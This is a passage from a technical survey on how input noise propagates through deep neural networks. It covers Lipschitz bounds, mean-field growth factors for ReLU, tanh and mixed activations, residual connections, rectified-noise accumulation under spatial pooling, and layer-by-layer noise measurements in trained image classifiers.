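To compare this with typical noise, let the ten layers be wide and square, with no activation function and with independent Gaussian weights of variance 1/N, where N is the width. Each layer then has a norm of almost exactly 2, but the root-mean-square of its singular values is 1. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, give the largest squared singular value of the product of L such layers as (L + 1)^(L+1)/L^L. This is 4 for one layer and 28.5 for ten. For a 32-by-32 colour image with σ = 0.05, the pixel noise has a typical length of 2.8, and after ten layers:

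| | Factor | Length of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 1,024 | 2,800 |
| Worst direction | 5.3 | 15 |
| Typical random noise | 1 | 2.8 |

The bound is too high by a factor of about 190 even for the worst direction, and by 1,024 for typical noise. It would be exact only if each layer mapped the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (2019) states this condition in terms of the layers' derivatives. Independent random layers almost never meet it.

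Activation functions and biases loosen the bound further. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give an example with two ReLU units in a row, y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y). The bound is a million, but y is never negative, so z is always 0 and the true constant is 0. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 can also raise the bound, even though the network's outputs stay the same. For a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits, Kuang and colleagues lowered the bound from 26.78 to 21.94 by rescaling alone. A much slower method based on semidefinite programming reached 17.88.

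The gap in that small network is modest, but researchers report that elsewhere the bound has been too high by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰. In one CIFAR-10 example, *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports a product bound of 727, while the largest value measured on the data was 19.28. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a measured value of this kind is a lower limit on the true constant, so the true constant lies between the two numbers.

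*Optimal estimates for the ℓp-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) proves that the true Lipschitz constant of a very wide random ReLU network without biases grows with the number of hidden layers L only like √ln(eL), up to a constant factor. This expression rises from 1 for one hidden layer to about 2.4 for a hundred, while the product bound grows exponentially over the same range.

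The bound is still useful. Kuang and colleagues train networks under a fixed limit on the product, using sine and cosine activations that keep the bound fairly tight, and often get better results than with more elaborate methods.

### The growth factor of a random network

A theory of typical growth needs assumptions about the weights. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, draw all weights at random, as most networks do before training. Each weight in a layer with N inputs is an independent Gaussian number with variance σ_w²/N, and each bias has variance σ_b². In a wide layer, the pre-activations for one image then follow a normal distribution with mean zero and some variance q. From one layer to the next,

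q_next = σ_w² E[φ(√q z)²] + σ_b²,

where z is a standard normal number. In their tanh networks, q often settles at a fixed value within four layers.

Now add a small shift whose mean square per unit is s². The activation function multiplies each unit's shift by its slope, which changes the mean square to s² E[φ′(√q z)²]. The next weighted sum adds N of these shifts with random weights of variance σ_w²/N, which multiplies the mean square by σ_w². The growth factor per layer is therefore

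χ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q z)²].

The biases cancel out of the shift and affect χ only through q. Since χ multiplies the shift's squared length, the length itself is multiplied by √χ at each layer. After 20 layers, the shift has 11% of its original length if χ = 0.8 and is 6.2 times as long if χ = 1.2.

Poole and colleagues call the region with χ below 1 the ordered phase and the region with χ above 1 the chaotic phase. The terms come from the study of dynamical systems, where time steps correspond to a network's layers. The Lyapunov exponent λ, also from that field, is the average logarithm of the stretch per step. Here it equals ½ ln χ, so it is negative in the ordered phase and positive in the chaotic phase. The textbook definition takes the limit of infinitely many steps, but *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out that only the finite-time version makes sense for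 a network of fixed depth.

The ordered phase shrinks every difference between inputs, which suppresses noise but also removes the difference between a cat and a dog. Let c be the cosine of the angle between two lists of pre-activations of equal length. The distance between them, relative to that length, is √(2(1 − c)). In the ordered phase, c tends to 1 for any two images, so they all end up with the same activations. In the chaotic phase, c settles at a value below 1, where the shift stops growing. If that value is 0, the final relative shift is √2 ≈ 1.41, and the noisy image's pre-activations are no more similar to those of its clean version than to those of any other image.

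Deep random networks are trainable only near the boundary at χ = 1, because elsewhere the signal is lost before the last layer. According to the same 2026 survey, Schoenholz and co-authors established this result, and Xiao and co-authors extended the approach to convolutional networks and trained one with 10,000 layers.

### ReLU and He initialization

ReLU has slope 1 on the positive half of the normal distribution and 0 on the other half, so the mean squared slope is ½ whatever q is, and

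χ = σ_w²/2.

He initialization, the standard starting point for ReLU networks, gives the weights a variance of 2/N and sets the biases to zero, so σ_w² is 2 and χ is exactly 1. Pennington and colleagues note that this is the only setting where a random ReLU network is on the boundary with a finite q.

Trinh and colleagues suggest that asymmetric functions such as ReLU can weaken a shift in the later layers. ReLU halves the mean square of the shift, but He-initialized weights double it, which cancels the effect. Any weakening in such a ReLU network must come from smaller weights or from structure that the random model leaves out.

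Smaller weights would not improve the ratio of noise to signal in a random ReLU network without biases. ReLU halves the mean square of the clean pre-activations, as it does for the shift, so both mean squares change by the same factor χ per layer. With σ_w² = 3, ten layers lengthen both a small shift and the clean activations 7.6-fold.

Even at χ = 1, a small shift keeps its size only on average over directions. For ten ReLU layers with He weights, the largest singular value is about 7.4 by the equations of Pennington and colleagues, and it grows roughly with the square root of the depth. Shifts in some other directions must therefore shrink to keep the average constant. Pennington and colleagues call it dynamical isometry when all singular values stay near 1. They show that ReLU networks cannot achieve this, but networks with S-shaped activation functions can if each weight matrix is orthogonal,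 meaning that it scales all lengths by the same factor.

The picture changes again when the reference is the distance between images. For He-initialized ReLU layers, the cosine between two images follows

c_next = c + (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π, with θ = arccos c.

Starting from c = 0, it rises to 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.87 after ten. The distance between the two images falls from 1.41 to 0.51 times the length of their activations, while a very small shift keeps its length. Relative to the distance between images, the noise has grown 2.8-fold. (Real photographs start with a higher cosine, because pixel values are never negative, so their distance has less far to fall.)

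Labatie (2019), in *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks*, analysed this kind of ratio for fully connected and convolutional networks. He divided the noise by the variation of the signal across images and positions, then compared the result with the same ratio at the input. With He initialization and no normalization, the ratio never falls with depth, apart from small random fluctuations. In his simulations with 200 layers of 512 units, the growth per layer gradually stopped because the activations had collapsed towards a single line, leaving almost every ReLU unit either on for all images or off for all of them.

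### Tanh and saturation

With tanh, χ depends on q, because the slope falls as the pre-activations move away from zero. Larger weights raise σ_w², but they also push more units into saturation and so lower the mean squared slope. Without biases, a tanh network with σ_w below 1 shrinks every input to zero. Above 1, it expands small inputs and contracts large ones until q settles. Two such settled states work out as follows:

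| σ_w² | Standard deviation of the pre-activations | Mean squared slope | χ | χ for ReLU with the same weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.54 | 1 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 1.27 |
| 12.1 | 3 | 0.17 | 2.10 | 6.0 |

Saturation thus prevents most of the extra growth. But it also stops the signal from growing, since q is constant from layer to layer, so with tanh any χ above 1 makes the relative shift grow as well. Over ten layers, a small shift becomes 2.3 times as long in the first case and 41 times as long in the second, provided it remains small. The ReLU network does better on relative shift despite its larger χ, because its signal grows as fast as the noise.

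Biases can move a tanh network into the ordered phase without its activations shrinking to zero. They add the same pattern to the pre-activations of every image, which makes the activations for noisy and clean versions of an image more alike, but also those for different images.

### A mixture of tanh and Swish units

Since χ depends on an average over units, a layer that combines two activation functions can behave in a way that falls between them. In *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, Lesser and Chowdhury (2026) permanently assign each unit Swish (another name for SiLU) with probability p and tanh otherwise. Their networks have no biases, and they set the weight variance so that very weak signals keep their strength. Because the slope at zero is 1 for tanh but ½ for Swish, σ_w² must rise from 1 for pure tanh to 4 for pure Swish.

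To locate the transition, we expand the average squared output for small signal variance q, which gives q − 2q² for tanh and q/4 + (3/16)q² for Swish. The weight variance is set so that the terms in q alone would keep the signal variance constant across layers. The terms in q² cancel when 2(1 − p) = (3/16)p, where p is the fraction of Swish units, so the transition is at p = 32/35 ≈ 0.91. The signal variance decays with depth when p is below this value and grows when it is above.

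In simulations with 20 layers of 500 units and inputs of variance 1, Lesser and Chowdhury found the transition at about 0.83. They attribute the difference to the size of the inputs, because the expansion holds only for small q. With an input variance of 0.05, the transition rose to about 0.89.

They measured the Lyapunov exponent by sending two copies of the activations through the network, one with a tiny random perturbation at right angles to the signal. At each layer they recorded the logarithm of the factor by which the perturbation had grown, then scaled the perturbation back to its original length so that it could neither vanish nor saturate. They averaged these logarithms over all layers after the first five. The exponent was negative when tanh units dominated, positive when Swish units dominated, and crossed zero near p = 0.83. At that value, the signal variance was also the same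 at every depth. The mixture therefore behaves much like ReLU in this respect, although all its units are smooth. Mixing tanh with ReLU does not work, because ReLU contributes no q² term to offset the one from tanh.

The exponent measures the absolute shift, and the signal also shrinks in the tanh-dominated networks, so a negative exponent here does not mean that tanh units remove noise from the signal. For small q, a tanh layer multiplies the mean squares of the signal and the shift by about 1 − 2q, so their ratio barely changes. At q = 1, Swish even does better in the previous section's one-layer figures, where tanh raises the relative shift by 9% and SiLU by 3%. Changing p also changes the weight variance, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the activation function.

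Lesser and Chowdhury also trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 units on handwritten digits and on small pictures of clothing. Test accuracy peaked at an intermediate p on both tasks. This suggests mixtures are worth trying, but the test images were clean, and two layers are too few for a growth factor slightly above or below 1 to have much effect. Another experiment used wrong training labels rather than noisy pixels.

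### Skip connections

In a residual network such as ResNet-50, a block turns its input x into x + F(x), where F stands for the block's own layers. If J is the Jacobian of F, the block as a whole has the Jacobian I + J, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged. An incoming shift u becomes u + Ju, and

‖u + Ju‖² = ‖u‖² + 2u·Ju + ‖Ju‖².

The middle term decides what happens. Suppose Ju is half as long as u:

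| Direction of Ju | Length after the block |
|---|---|
| Same as u | 1.5 |
| At right angles to u | 1.12 |
| Opposite to u | 0.5 |

If Ju is close to zero, because F barely responds to noise in that direction, the block preserves the shift. If Ju equals −u, the block cancels it. A block can therefore remove noise only by computing an estimate of the noise and subtracting it. A layer without a skip connection can remove noise by having small weights in the noise's direction.

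The middle row covers random blocks. Their outputs have no preferred relation to u, so the middle term averages to zero and the squared length grows by a factor of 1 plus the growth factor of F. Ten blocks whose F has a growth factor of 1 lengthen a shift 32-fold, whereas ten plain layers with the same growth factor would leave it unchanged. Blocks that make small changes lengthen a shift much less. If each J is a random Gaussian matrix of norm 0.2, it typically multiplies a shift's length by 0.1, and ten blocks lengthen the shift by about 5%. The norms alone guarantee only that the total factor lies between 0.8¹⁰ = 0.11 and 1.2¹⁰ = 6.2.

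Shifts in all directions can pass through small enough blocks almost unchanged. *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way* (2018) extends the singular-value calculation to residual networks and shows that isometry is possible in them for any activation function, including ReLU.

Skip connections matter even more in combination with batch normalization. In Labatie's analysis, batch normalization without skip connections makes the ratio of noise to signal grow exponentially with depth, because the rescaling amplifies channels that carry little signal, along with the noise in them. Adding skip connections slows the growth to a power of the depth by limiting how much noise each new block can add. Each block adds a term to the sum that runs through the network, so block l contributes only about 1/(l + 1) of the variance, and the squared ratio grows by a factor of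 the form 1 + η/(l + 1). With η = 1, a hundred blocks raise the ratio of noise to signal about 7-fold. Without this dilution, the squared ratio would grow by a factor of 1 + η = 2 per block, and a hundred blocks would raise the ratio by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

### Assumptions that training can break

These growth factors assume random, independent weights. Training adjusts successive layers together, so a layer may stretch the direction in which the previous layer concentrated the noise, as in the 6.4-fold case above, or suppress it. Training also fits the weights to the images, as the layer cushions of Arora and colleagues suggest, and χ does not include this effect.

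After training, a single growth factor no longer describes the network. Storm, Linander and Bec (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, found ridges of large exponents between the regions that a trained network assigns to different classes. These ridges depend on the training method and on the layer where they are measured. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, proved this dependence for an ideal classifier of two equally common classes, each a round Gaussian cloud of points. The class boundary is the same whether the classifier is trained with squared error or with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, and the sensitivity of the output probability always peaks there. The sensitivity of the score from which that probability is computed peaks at the boundary with squared error but is the same everywhere with cross-entropy.

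The theory can replace a sum over units by an average only when layers are very wide. In narrower networks, the random deviations of each layer multiply together and so compound with depth. In Labatie's simulations of 200-layer networks with 128 units per layer, the logarithm of the squared shift drifted slowly downwards while its spread widened. He initialization still keeps the mean of the squared shift constant, but a few networks with very large shifts raise that mean, while in most networks the shift shrinks. Proofs can require enormous widths. The result of Dirksen and colleagues needs a width of at least the order of dL⁶ ln(eL) for d inputs and L layers, which for ten layers and a 32-by-32 colour image is about ten billion units per layer, before a constant factor. Training can make the average less reliable if it causes many units to respond alike, because a layer of 500 units with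 20 distinct responses averages over only 20 different values.

A product of Jacobians treats every slope as fixed, which is accurate only for very small perturbations. If a ReLU unit has a clean pre-activation of 0.1 and the noise shifts it by −0.3, the fixed slope predicts that the activation also changes by −0.3, but it can only fall by 0.1, to 0. Units near zero also rectify the noise, giving it a positive mean that χ leaves out. This offset is a consistent pattern, so the next layer may amplify it differently from random noise. Training can make units cross zero more often by enlarging the weights or moving pre-activations closer to zero, and a growth factor computed for σ = 0.001 may then be wrong for σ = 0.1.

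## ReLU followed by spatial pooling: a mechanism tested on simplified tasks

ReLU gives the noise in each unit a positive offset, and these offsets add up when a later layer sums over many units. In *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*, Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2023) argue that this is why training can make a convolutional network more sensitive to random noise. They support the argument with a derivation, experiments on very simple artificial images, and less direct evidence from ordinary image classifiers.

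### Low test error and high noise sensitivity

The puzzle they set out to explain comes from *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets* (Petrini, Favero and colleagues, 2021), which compared how networks respond to two kinds of image change. A small smooth deformation (a diffeomorphism), such as a slight stretch, moves the contents of the picture by about one pixel. White noise changes every pixel value independently. Petrini and colleagues gave the noise the same length as the change in pixel values that the deformation causes, so the two changes are equal in size.

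Let f(x) be the network's output for an image x, or the activations of one hidden layer. Let τ(x) be the deformed image and η the noise. The measures are

D = E‖f(τ(x)) − f(x)‖² / E‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖²,

G = E‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖² / E‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖²,

R = D/G,

where x₁ and x₂ are two randomly chosen test images. D is the sensitivity to deformations and G the sensitivity to noise. The square root of G is a relative shift, with the typical distance between two images as its reference. If G is 0.04, noise typically moves the activations by 20% of that distance. Multiplying all activations by ten leaves G unchanged, but a layer that moves all images closer together can raise it, as He-initialized ReLU layers do.

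Before training, R is close to 1. In the modern networks that Petrini and colleagues trained, it generally fell to between 0.01 and 0.1. They then compared the measures with the test error on clean images across many architectures, 15 of them on CIFAR-10. The table gives the correlations, calculated on logarithms:

| Dataset | Error and D | Error and G | Error and R |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | −0.85 | 0.97 |
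| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.72 | −0.68 | 0.94 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.69 | −0.66 | 0.74 |
| MNIST | 0.71 | −0.43 | 0.75 |
| SVHN (digits) | 0.87 | −0.28 | 0.81 |

The negative numbers mean that networks with lower error tended to be more sensitive to noise. This link is strong on CIFAR-10 and weak on SVHN, where D alone correlates with error better than R does. Tomasini and colleagues found the link again after adding some noise to the CIFAR-10 training set, so it doesn't depend on noiseless training images.

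G also rose with the number of training images. Petrini and colleagues suggest that an accurate network must change its output steeply near the boundary between two classes, and that this steepness raises G. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (Tomasini and Wyart, 2024) later offered an explanation for why networks become insensitive to deformations. If a few strokes define a drawing, moving them slightly does not change what it shows. In the paper's artificial data, networks became insensitive to such movements at the same training-set size at which they learned the features needed for the task. Neither account explains how noise sensitivity builds up from one hidden layer to the next, which rectified noise could explain.

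A network with a high G can still be accurate on noisy inputs, since its margins may have grown too. Cohen and Gilmore found that a plain two-layer network lost less accuracy to noise the longer it trained, up to 500 passes through the data. Their network was fully connected, so it lacked the spatial filters that Tomasini and colleagues' mechanism requires.

### Averaging noise before and after ReLU

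A convolutional filter whose weights are all equal adds up neighbouring activations, so a network can learn spatial pooling even without a pooling layer. This sum changes little when a feature moves by a pixel, so training can easily lower D by learning to pool.

Suppose 16 neighbouring units have clean pre-activations of 0 and independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation s. Without ReLU, positive and negative noise values partly cancel, and the average has a root-mean-square error of s/√16 = 0.25s. With ReLU, each unit has a mean of 0.399s and a variance of 0.341s², as calculated for one layer. Averaging divides the variance by 16 but leaves the mean alone, so the error is

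√(0.159s² + 0.341s²/16) ≈ 0.42s.

For other window sizes:

| Units averaged | Error without ReLU | Error with ReLU | Ratio of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00s | 0.71s | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.50s | 0.49s | 0.98 |
| 16 | 0.25s | 0.42s | 2.9 |
| 64 | 0.125s | 0.41s | 10.5 |
| 256 | 0.063s | 0.40s | 41 |

For windows of four or fewer units, ReLU gives the smaller error because it halves the mean square and averaging over so few units would cancel little of the noise anyway. The errors would be equal at π + 1 ≈ 4.14 units. For larger windows, ReLU gives the larger error, which levels off at 0.399s as the window grows.

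*Impact of internal noise on convolutional neural networks* (2025) similarly reports that when noise arises inside the network, mean pooling greatly reduces noise that is independent between units but has little effect on noise that they share. The offset from ReLU acts like shared noise because it has the same sign in every unit.

### The two-pixel tasks

To study pooling on its own, Tomasini and colleagues designed two classification tasks in which every image has two bright pixels on a black background.

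In the distance task, the label is +1 if the two bright pixels are closer than a set distance and −1 if they are farther apart. No image has its pixels separated by a distance close to this threshold, so moving a pixel by one position does not change the label. In the patch task, a fixed grid divides the image into patches, and the label is +1 if both bright pixels lie in the same patch. In both tasks, a network can find the label by summing the brightness in windows of the right size and checking whether any window contains both pixels.

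Standard architectures trained on the distance task showed the same pattern as on photographs. Architectures with lower test error were less sensitive to deformations and more sensitive to noise, and both trends built up through the layers.

### Why G grows with the receptive field

The derivation uses one-dimensional images of L pixels and treats each early layer as a single channel with equal positive weights and no bias. The effective receptive field A is the size of the region over which the network has spread or summed a single input pixel.

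In the patch task, the easier case, the network moves filters of F pixels F pixels at a time, so the windows do not overlap. After k layers there are L/A units, each summing A = Fᵏ pixels.

- A bright pixel keeps its height at every layer, because all the other pixels in its window are black. The typical distance between two images therefore stays about the same.
- Without ReLU, the noise in one unit is a sum of A independent values and has mean square As². Over L/A units this adds up to Ls², whatever A is, so G is constant.
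- With ReLU, the mean of the sum is 0.399As and its variance is 0.341As². Its mean square is therefore 0.159A²s² + 0.341As², and over all units this adds up to Ls²(0.159A + 0.341). For large A, G grows in proportion to A.

Only the first ReLU changes any values. Its outputs are non-negative and the filters are positive, so later ReLUs never receive a negative input. The factor 0.159A + 0.341 also appears as the last column of the table above.

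In the network for the distance task, the filters move one pixel at a time and their windows overlap. Repeated averaging turns a bright pixel into a bell-shaped bump whose width A grows like √k. This spreads the same total brightness over more positions, so the squared length of the bump falls like 1/√k. Averaging leaves the mean of the rectified noise unchanged because it is the same at every position. Dividing this constant background by the shrinking signal makes G proportional to √k, and therefore to A. Without ReLU there is no background, and the squared noise falls like 1/√k together with the signal, so G again stays constant.

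A deformation that moves a bright pixel by one position changes a wide bump only slightly, and D falls like 1/A². With non-overlapping windows, the move changes the output only if the pixel crosses a border, which happens with a probability of about 1/A, so D falls like 1/A. Pooling therefore lowers D and raises G. If accurate networks pool more, this would link low error to high noise sensitivity.

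### Fits and filters

Tomasini and colleagues trained simple ReLU networks with 1,000 channels per layer on both tasks. For the distance task they used strips of 32 pixels, 12 layers and filters of three pixels. For the patch task they used strips of 128 pixels, patches of 32 pixels, seven layers and filters of two pixels. All the networks reached zero test error. After training, D and G followed the predicted scaling through the early layers, whereas both had been constant with depth before training.

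The learned filters also look like pooling. In the distance task, training changed the average first-layer filter from (0.013, 0.002, −0.007) to (0.293, 0.261, 0.293), and the average filters stayed positive through layer 9. Replacing all the filters in a layer with their average barely changed the sensitivities in the early layers, which supports treating each of those layers as a single channel.

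For the distance task, however, Tomasini and colleagues measured G by injecting noise already passed through ReLU, because ordinary Gaussian noise did not yet show the predicted growth at this depth. A direct calculation with ideal averaging filters shows why. Each first-layer unit averages three noise values before any ReLU acts, which cancels part of the noise, and even after 12 layers a bright pixel has spread over only about ten positions. In this calculation, G rises about 1.7-fold from the first layer to the twelfth with ordinary noise and about 2.4-fold with already rectified noise, compared with 3.5-fold under the √k rule. The mechanism still operates with ordinary noise, but the scaling law describes much wider pooling than this network performs.

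### Pooling in VGG networks

Tomasini and colleagues examined VGG networks trained on photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found that R fell from layer to layer. Spatial pooling could cause this, but so could channel pooling, in which a layer combines channels that respond to differently stretched or rotated versions of the same pattern.

Randomly rewiring the connections between the channels of successive layers, while leaving the weights inside each filter unchanged, separates the effects of the two kinds of pooling because it destroys channel pooling and preserves spatial pooling. If the networks used only spatial pooling, R would fall as much as it did before the rewiring, and if they used only channel pooling, it would stay flat. R fell, but less than before, so the networks use both.

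They also split each 3-by-3 filter into nine patterns, from a constant one to rapidly alternating ones. In an 11-layer VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, training shifted the filters of layers 2 to 6 towards the smooth patterns but not those of layers 1, 7 and 8. The rewiring had the largest effect at layers 1, 7 and 8, as expected if those layers rely mostly on channel pooling. On ImageNet, the filters became smoother in every layer except the first.

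These experiments are good evidence that trained classifiers pool over space, but much weaker evidence about rectification, because neither separates the offset from the rest of the noise. Kim and colleagues proved that max-pooling layers, which VGG networks also contain, add a positive offset of their own. Petrini and colleagues found that G rose with the size of the training set in both ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, although EfficientNet-B0 uses Swish instead of ReLU. Swish produces a much smaller offset for weak noise, so the sharp corner of ReLU is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

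### The tanh control

The most direct test of rectification was to replace ReLU with tanh in the network for the distance task. Because tanh is odd, noise around zero keeps its zero mean and can cancel during pooling. As predicted, G was much lower than with ReLU and nearly constant through much of the network. D was similar in the two networks' early layers, so the lower G was not simply due to a lack of pooling.

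The comparison is not perfectly controlled. The tanh network took about ten times as long to fit the training data, and Tomasini and colleagues lowered its learning rate from 0.01 to 0.003. Its filters in layers 3 to 6 also kept more of the rapidly alternating patterns, so some of the difference in G could come from the filters. Swapping the activation function while keeping the same filters would show whether it does.

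A constant G means only that pooling no longer makes the relative shift worse in the tanh network. It does not mean that the network is insensitive to noise, although Tomasini and colleagues describe it that way in places. The control covers one simple network on one artificial task, so it does not show whether the link between low error and high noise sensitivity would disappear in tanh networks trained on photographs.

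### How far the idealized case carries over

In a two-pixel strip, almost every unit has a clean pre-activation of zero, where ReLU's offset is largest. Photographs have fewer empty regions. If half the units in a pooling window are well above zero and half are at zero, the average offset is about 0.2s instead of 0.4s.

Biases could matter even more. If training gives the units a bias of −s, those that would otherwise be at zero have an offset of only 0.083s. ReLU then leaves less noise than using no activation function for windows of up to about 130 units, but the bias also reduces the signal of active units by s. A convolutional network could learn such a bias, but the derivation omits biases.

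A correction learned at one noise level may also be wrong at another. In *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs*, Eckstein and Srinivasan (2026) trained networks with noise added before a rectifying function. With enough training noise, the networks often performed best when the test noise was close to the training level, and removing the noise made their average outputs wrong. Networks trained with noise added after the function performed best without noise at test time. Most of the networks were recurrent, feeding their own activations back as input, but the preference for noise also appeared in a feedforward network trained to compute a sine. These results independently support the idea that the offset is a real source of error, though they do not test image classification.

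Mixing positive and negative weights also weakens the accumulation. For example, an edge filter with weights ½ and −½ cancels an offset that is equal in both inputs. The assumption that filters are positive held for the early layers in the two-pixel tasks, but the VGG filters became smoother on average, not uniform.

The signal in these tasks is sparse, and a single bright pixel fades under averaging just as independent noise does, which is why G stays constant without ReLU. If an object fills the pooling window, averaging keeps its brightness and reduces independent noise, so the relative shift would fall. Removing ReLU could therefore help more on large, uniform objects than the two-pixel tasks suggest, unless the object's brightness keeps the ReLU units active, in which case removing ReLU would change little.

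### Would functions closer to odd help?

Tomasini and colleagues suggest using activation functions that are odd over a range wider than the expected noise. They expect noise sensitivity to depend on how close the function is to being odd. They leave the effect on performance to future work.

ReLU, SiLU and GELU are each the sum of the line z/2 and an even function, which has the same value at z and −z, according to *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026). When symmetric noise is centred on zero, the line averages to zero and the even part produces the whole offset. For ReLU the even part is |z|/2. For SiLU it is about z²/4 near zero, which explains the small offset in the one-layer analysis. With noise of s = 0.1, SiLU's offset is 0.0025, while the random part of an average over n units is about 0.05/√n. The offset therefore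 exceeds the random part only in windows of more than 400 units, whereas three units are enough with ReLU.

This arithmetic favours smooth functions under weak noise, but the available experiments give the idea little support. In *Geometric Monomial (GEM)* (2026), networks with the smooth activations SiLU and GELU, trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, both fell from about 92% accuracy to about 60% at σ = 0.05. *Analyzing Stability of Convolutional Neural Networks in the Frequency Domain* (2015) compared a tanh network with a ReLU network and concluded that tanh does not necessarily make a network more robust to added noise. However, the two networks differed in more than their activation function.

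Yoon and Lim report better accuracy under noise for functions with a mean output near zero, but each output of their functions also depends on the whole layer. That is a much larger change than making an element-wise function closer to an odd function. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) reports that the activation function has little influence on what a network learns from very noisy images. That result concerns accuracy on clean test images, so it is only indirectly relevant to the suggestion.

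An odd activation function is not enough to prevent high sensitivity to noise. The sign function, which outputs −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, is odd but jumps at zero. *Annealed correlation and quenched noise sensitivity in biased deep neural networks* (2026) proves that deep random networks built from it can be highly sensitive to noise, even with random biases. A fair test of the suggestion would vary only the even part of a smooth activation function, keep the filters fixed, and measure G at several noise levels and pooling widths.

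## Measurements inside trained networks: where shifts fade and where they grow

Researchers measure how trained networks respond to noise because calculations with random weights cannot establish it. They run a clean image and a noisy copy through the same network and compare the activations layer by layer. The shift fades with depth in some measurements and grows in others. Some of these results only seem to disagree, because researchers divide the shift by different quantities.

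### Comparing two copies of an image

The basic experiment has four steps.

1. Run the clean image x through the trained network and store the activations a_l(x) of every layer l.
2. Add noise η to the pixels, run the image again and store a_l(x + η).
3. Subtract one from the other to get each layer's activation shift, and divide its length by a reference.
4. Repeat for many images and noise samples, and average.

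If the reference is the length of the clean activations, the relative shift for one image is

r_l = ‖a_l(x + η) − a_l(x)‖ / ‖a_l(x)‖.

Measuring how noise changes activations requires turning off any randomness inside the network. Dropout, for example, disables random units during training, and leaving it on would produce different activations even for two identical images. The two images compared must also show the same picture, because activations usually differ much more between pictures of two cats than between copies of one picture with and without mild noise. *Improving Image Classification Robustness through Selective CNN-Filters Fine-Tuning* (Bianchi, Vendra and colleagues, 2019) calls such matched copies "associative pairs".

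The definition of length matters too. Some researchers use the square root of the summed squares (the L2 norm), and others use the sum of the absolute values (the L1 norm). Suppose 100 units each have an activation of 1. A shift of 0.1 in every unit is 10% under either norm. A shift of 1 in a single unit is still 10% under L2, but only 1% under L1. Noise that becomes concentrated in fewer units with depth can therefore fade under L1 while holding steady under L2.

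The method of averaging can make a similar difference. If noise shifts the activations of two images by 1 each, and their clean activations have lengths 1 and 9, the average of the two shift-to-length ratios is 0.56, while the average shift divided by the average length is 0.2.

A single number per layer also hides differences between filters. Bianchi and colleagues compared the outputs of each filter under Gaussian noise and blur, in networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and found that some filters' outputs changed much more than others'. They ranked the filters with the Borda count, a voting method that adds up rankings, and retrained only the most affected ones on distorted images.

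Bianchi and colleagues also summarize earlier experiments on noise and blur. Noise changed many activations as early as the first layer. Blur barely changed the early responses but considerably changed the last layer's activations, so a small shift near the input can still lead to a large one near the output.

### Adding noise at a hidden layer

In a variant of the experiment, the researcher keeps the image clean, adds noise to the activations of one hidden layer, and measures the shift in the later layers. This helps to identify which layers make the shift grow. If pixel noise produces a large shift at layer 10, any of the first ten layers could be responsible, but adding noise just before layer 10 tests that layer alone.

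*APEX* (2026) uses this variant to probe networks while keeping the input and weights fixed, and treats pixel noise as a constrained special case of it. For example, the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network described in the introduction turns 3,072 pixel values into 98,304 activations, so small pixel changes can move those activations in at most 3,072 independent directions. When independent noise is added to all 98,304 activations, on average only 1/32 of its squared length lies in those directions, and no small pixel change could produce the rest.

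The later layers may affect fresh noise and noise from earlier layers quite differently. In the earlier two-layer example, the second layer typically amplifies fresh noise added just before it 2.24-fold. Noise that has already passed through the first layer grows 2.86-fold if the second layer is a copy of the first, and 1.34-fold if the second layer swaps the strong and weak directions.

Noise added after a ReLU can also make some activations negative, which pixel noise never does.

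### Fading noise in VGG-19

The best-known injection experiment comes from Arora and colleagues, who used a VGG-19 that classified 92.45% of the CIFAR-10 validation images correctly. They added Gaussian noise to one layer's input, with the noise's norm set to 10% of the input's norm. They then measured the shift in each later layer's pre-activations, relative to the norm of the clean pre-activations. They repeated this with noise added at different layers, and the relative shift fell rapidly as it passed through the higher layers.

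The one-layer comparison between signal and random directions extends to this case. Let x now be the clean input at the point of injection, with h entries, and let J be the Jacobian of all the layers from there to some later layer. For small noise of relative size ε, the typical shift at the later layer is ε‖x‖‖J‖_F/√h. In a ReLU network without biases, the clean signal there is exactly Jx. The relative shift is therefore

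ε · ‖J‖_F‖x‖ / (√h ‖Jx‖).

Random noise typically shrinks relative to the activations when the layers together stretch the actual activations more than they stretch a random direction. Arora and colleagues measured this balance using what they call the interlayer cushion. In their VGG-19, the cushion was large enough to rule out typical relative growth for noise starting at any layer except the first. This exception matters for images because pixel noise enters before the first layer.

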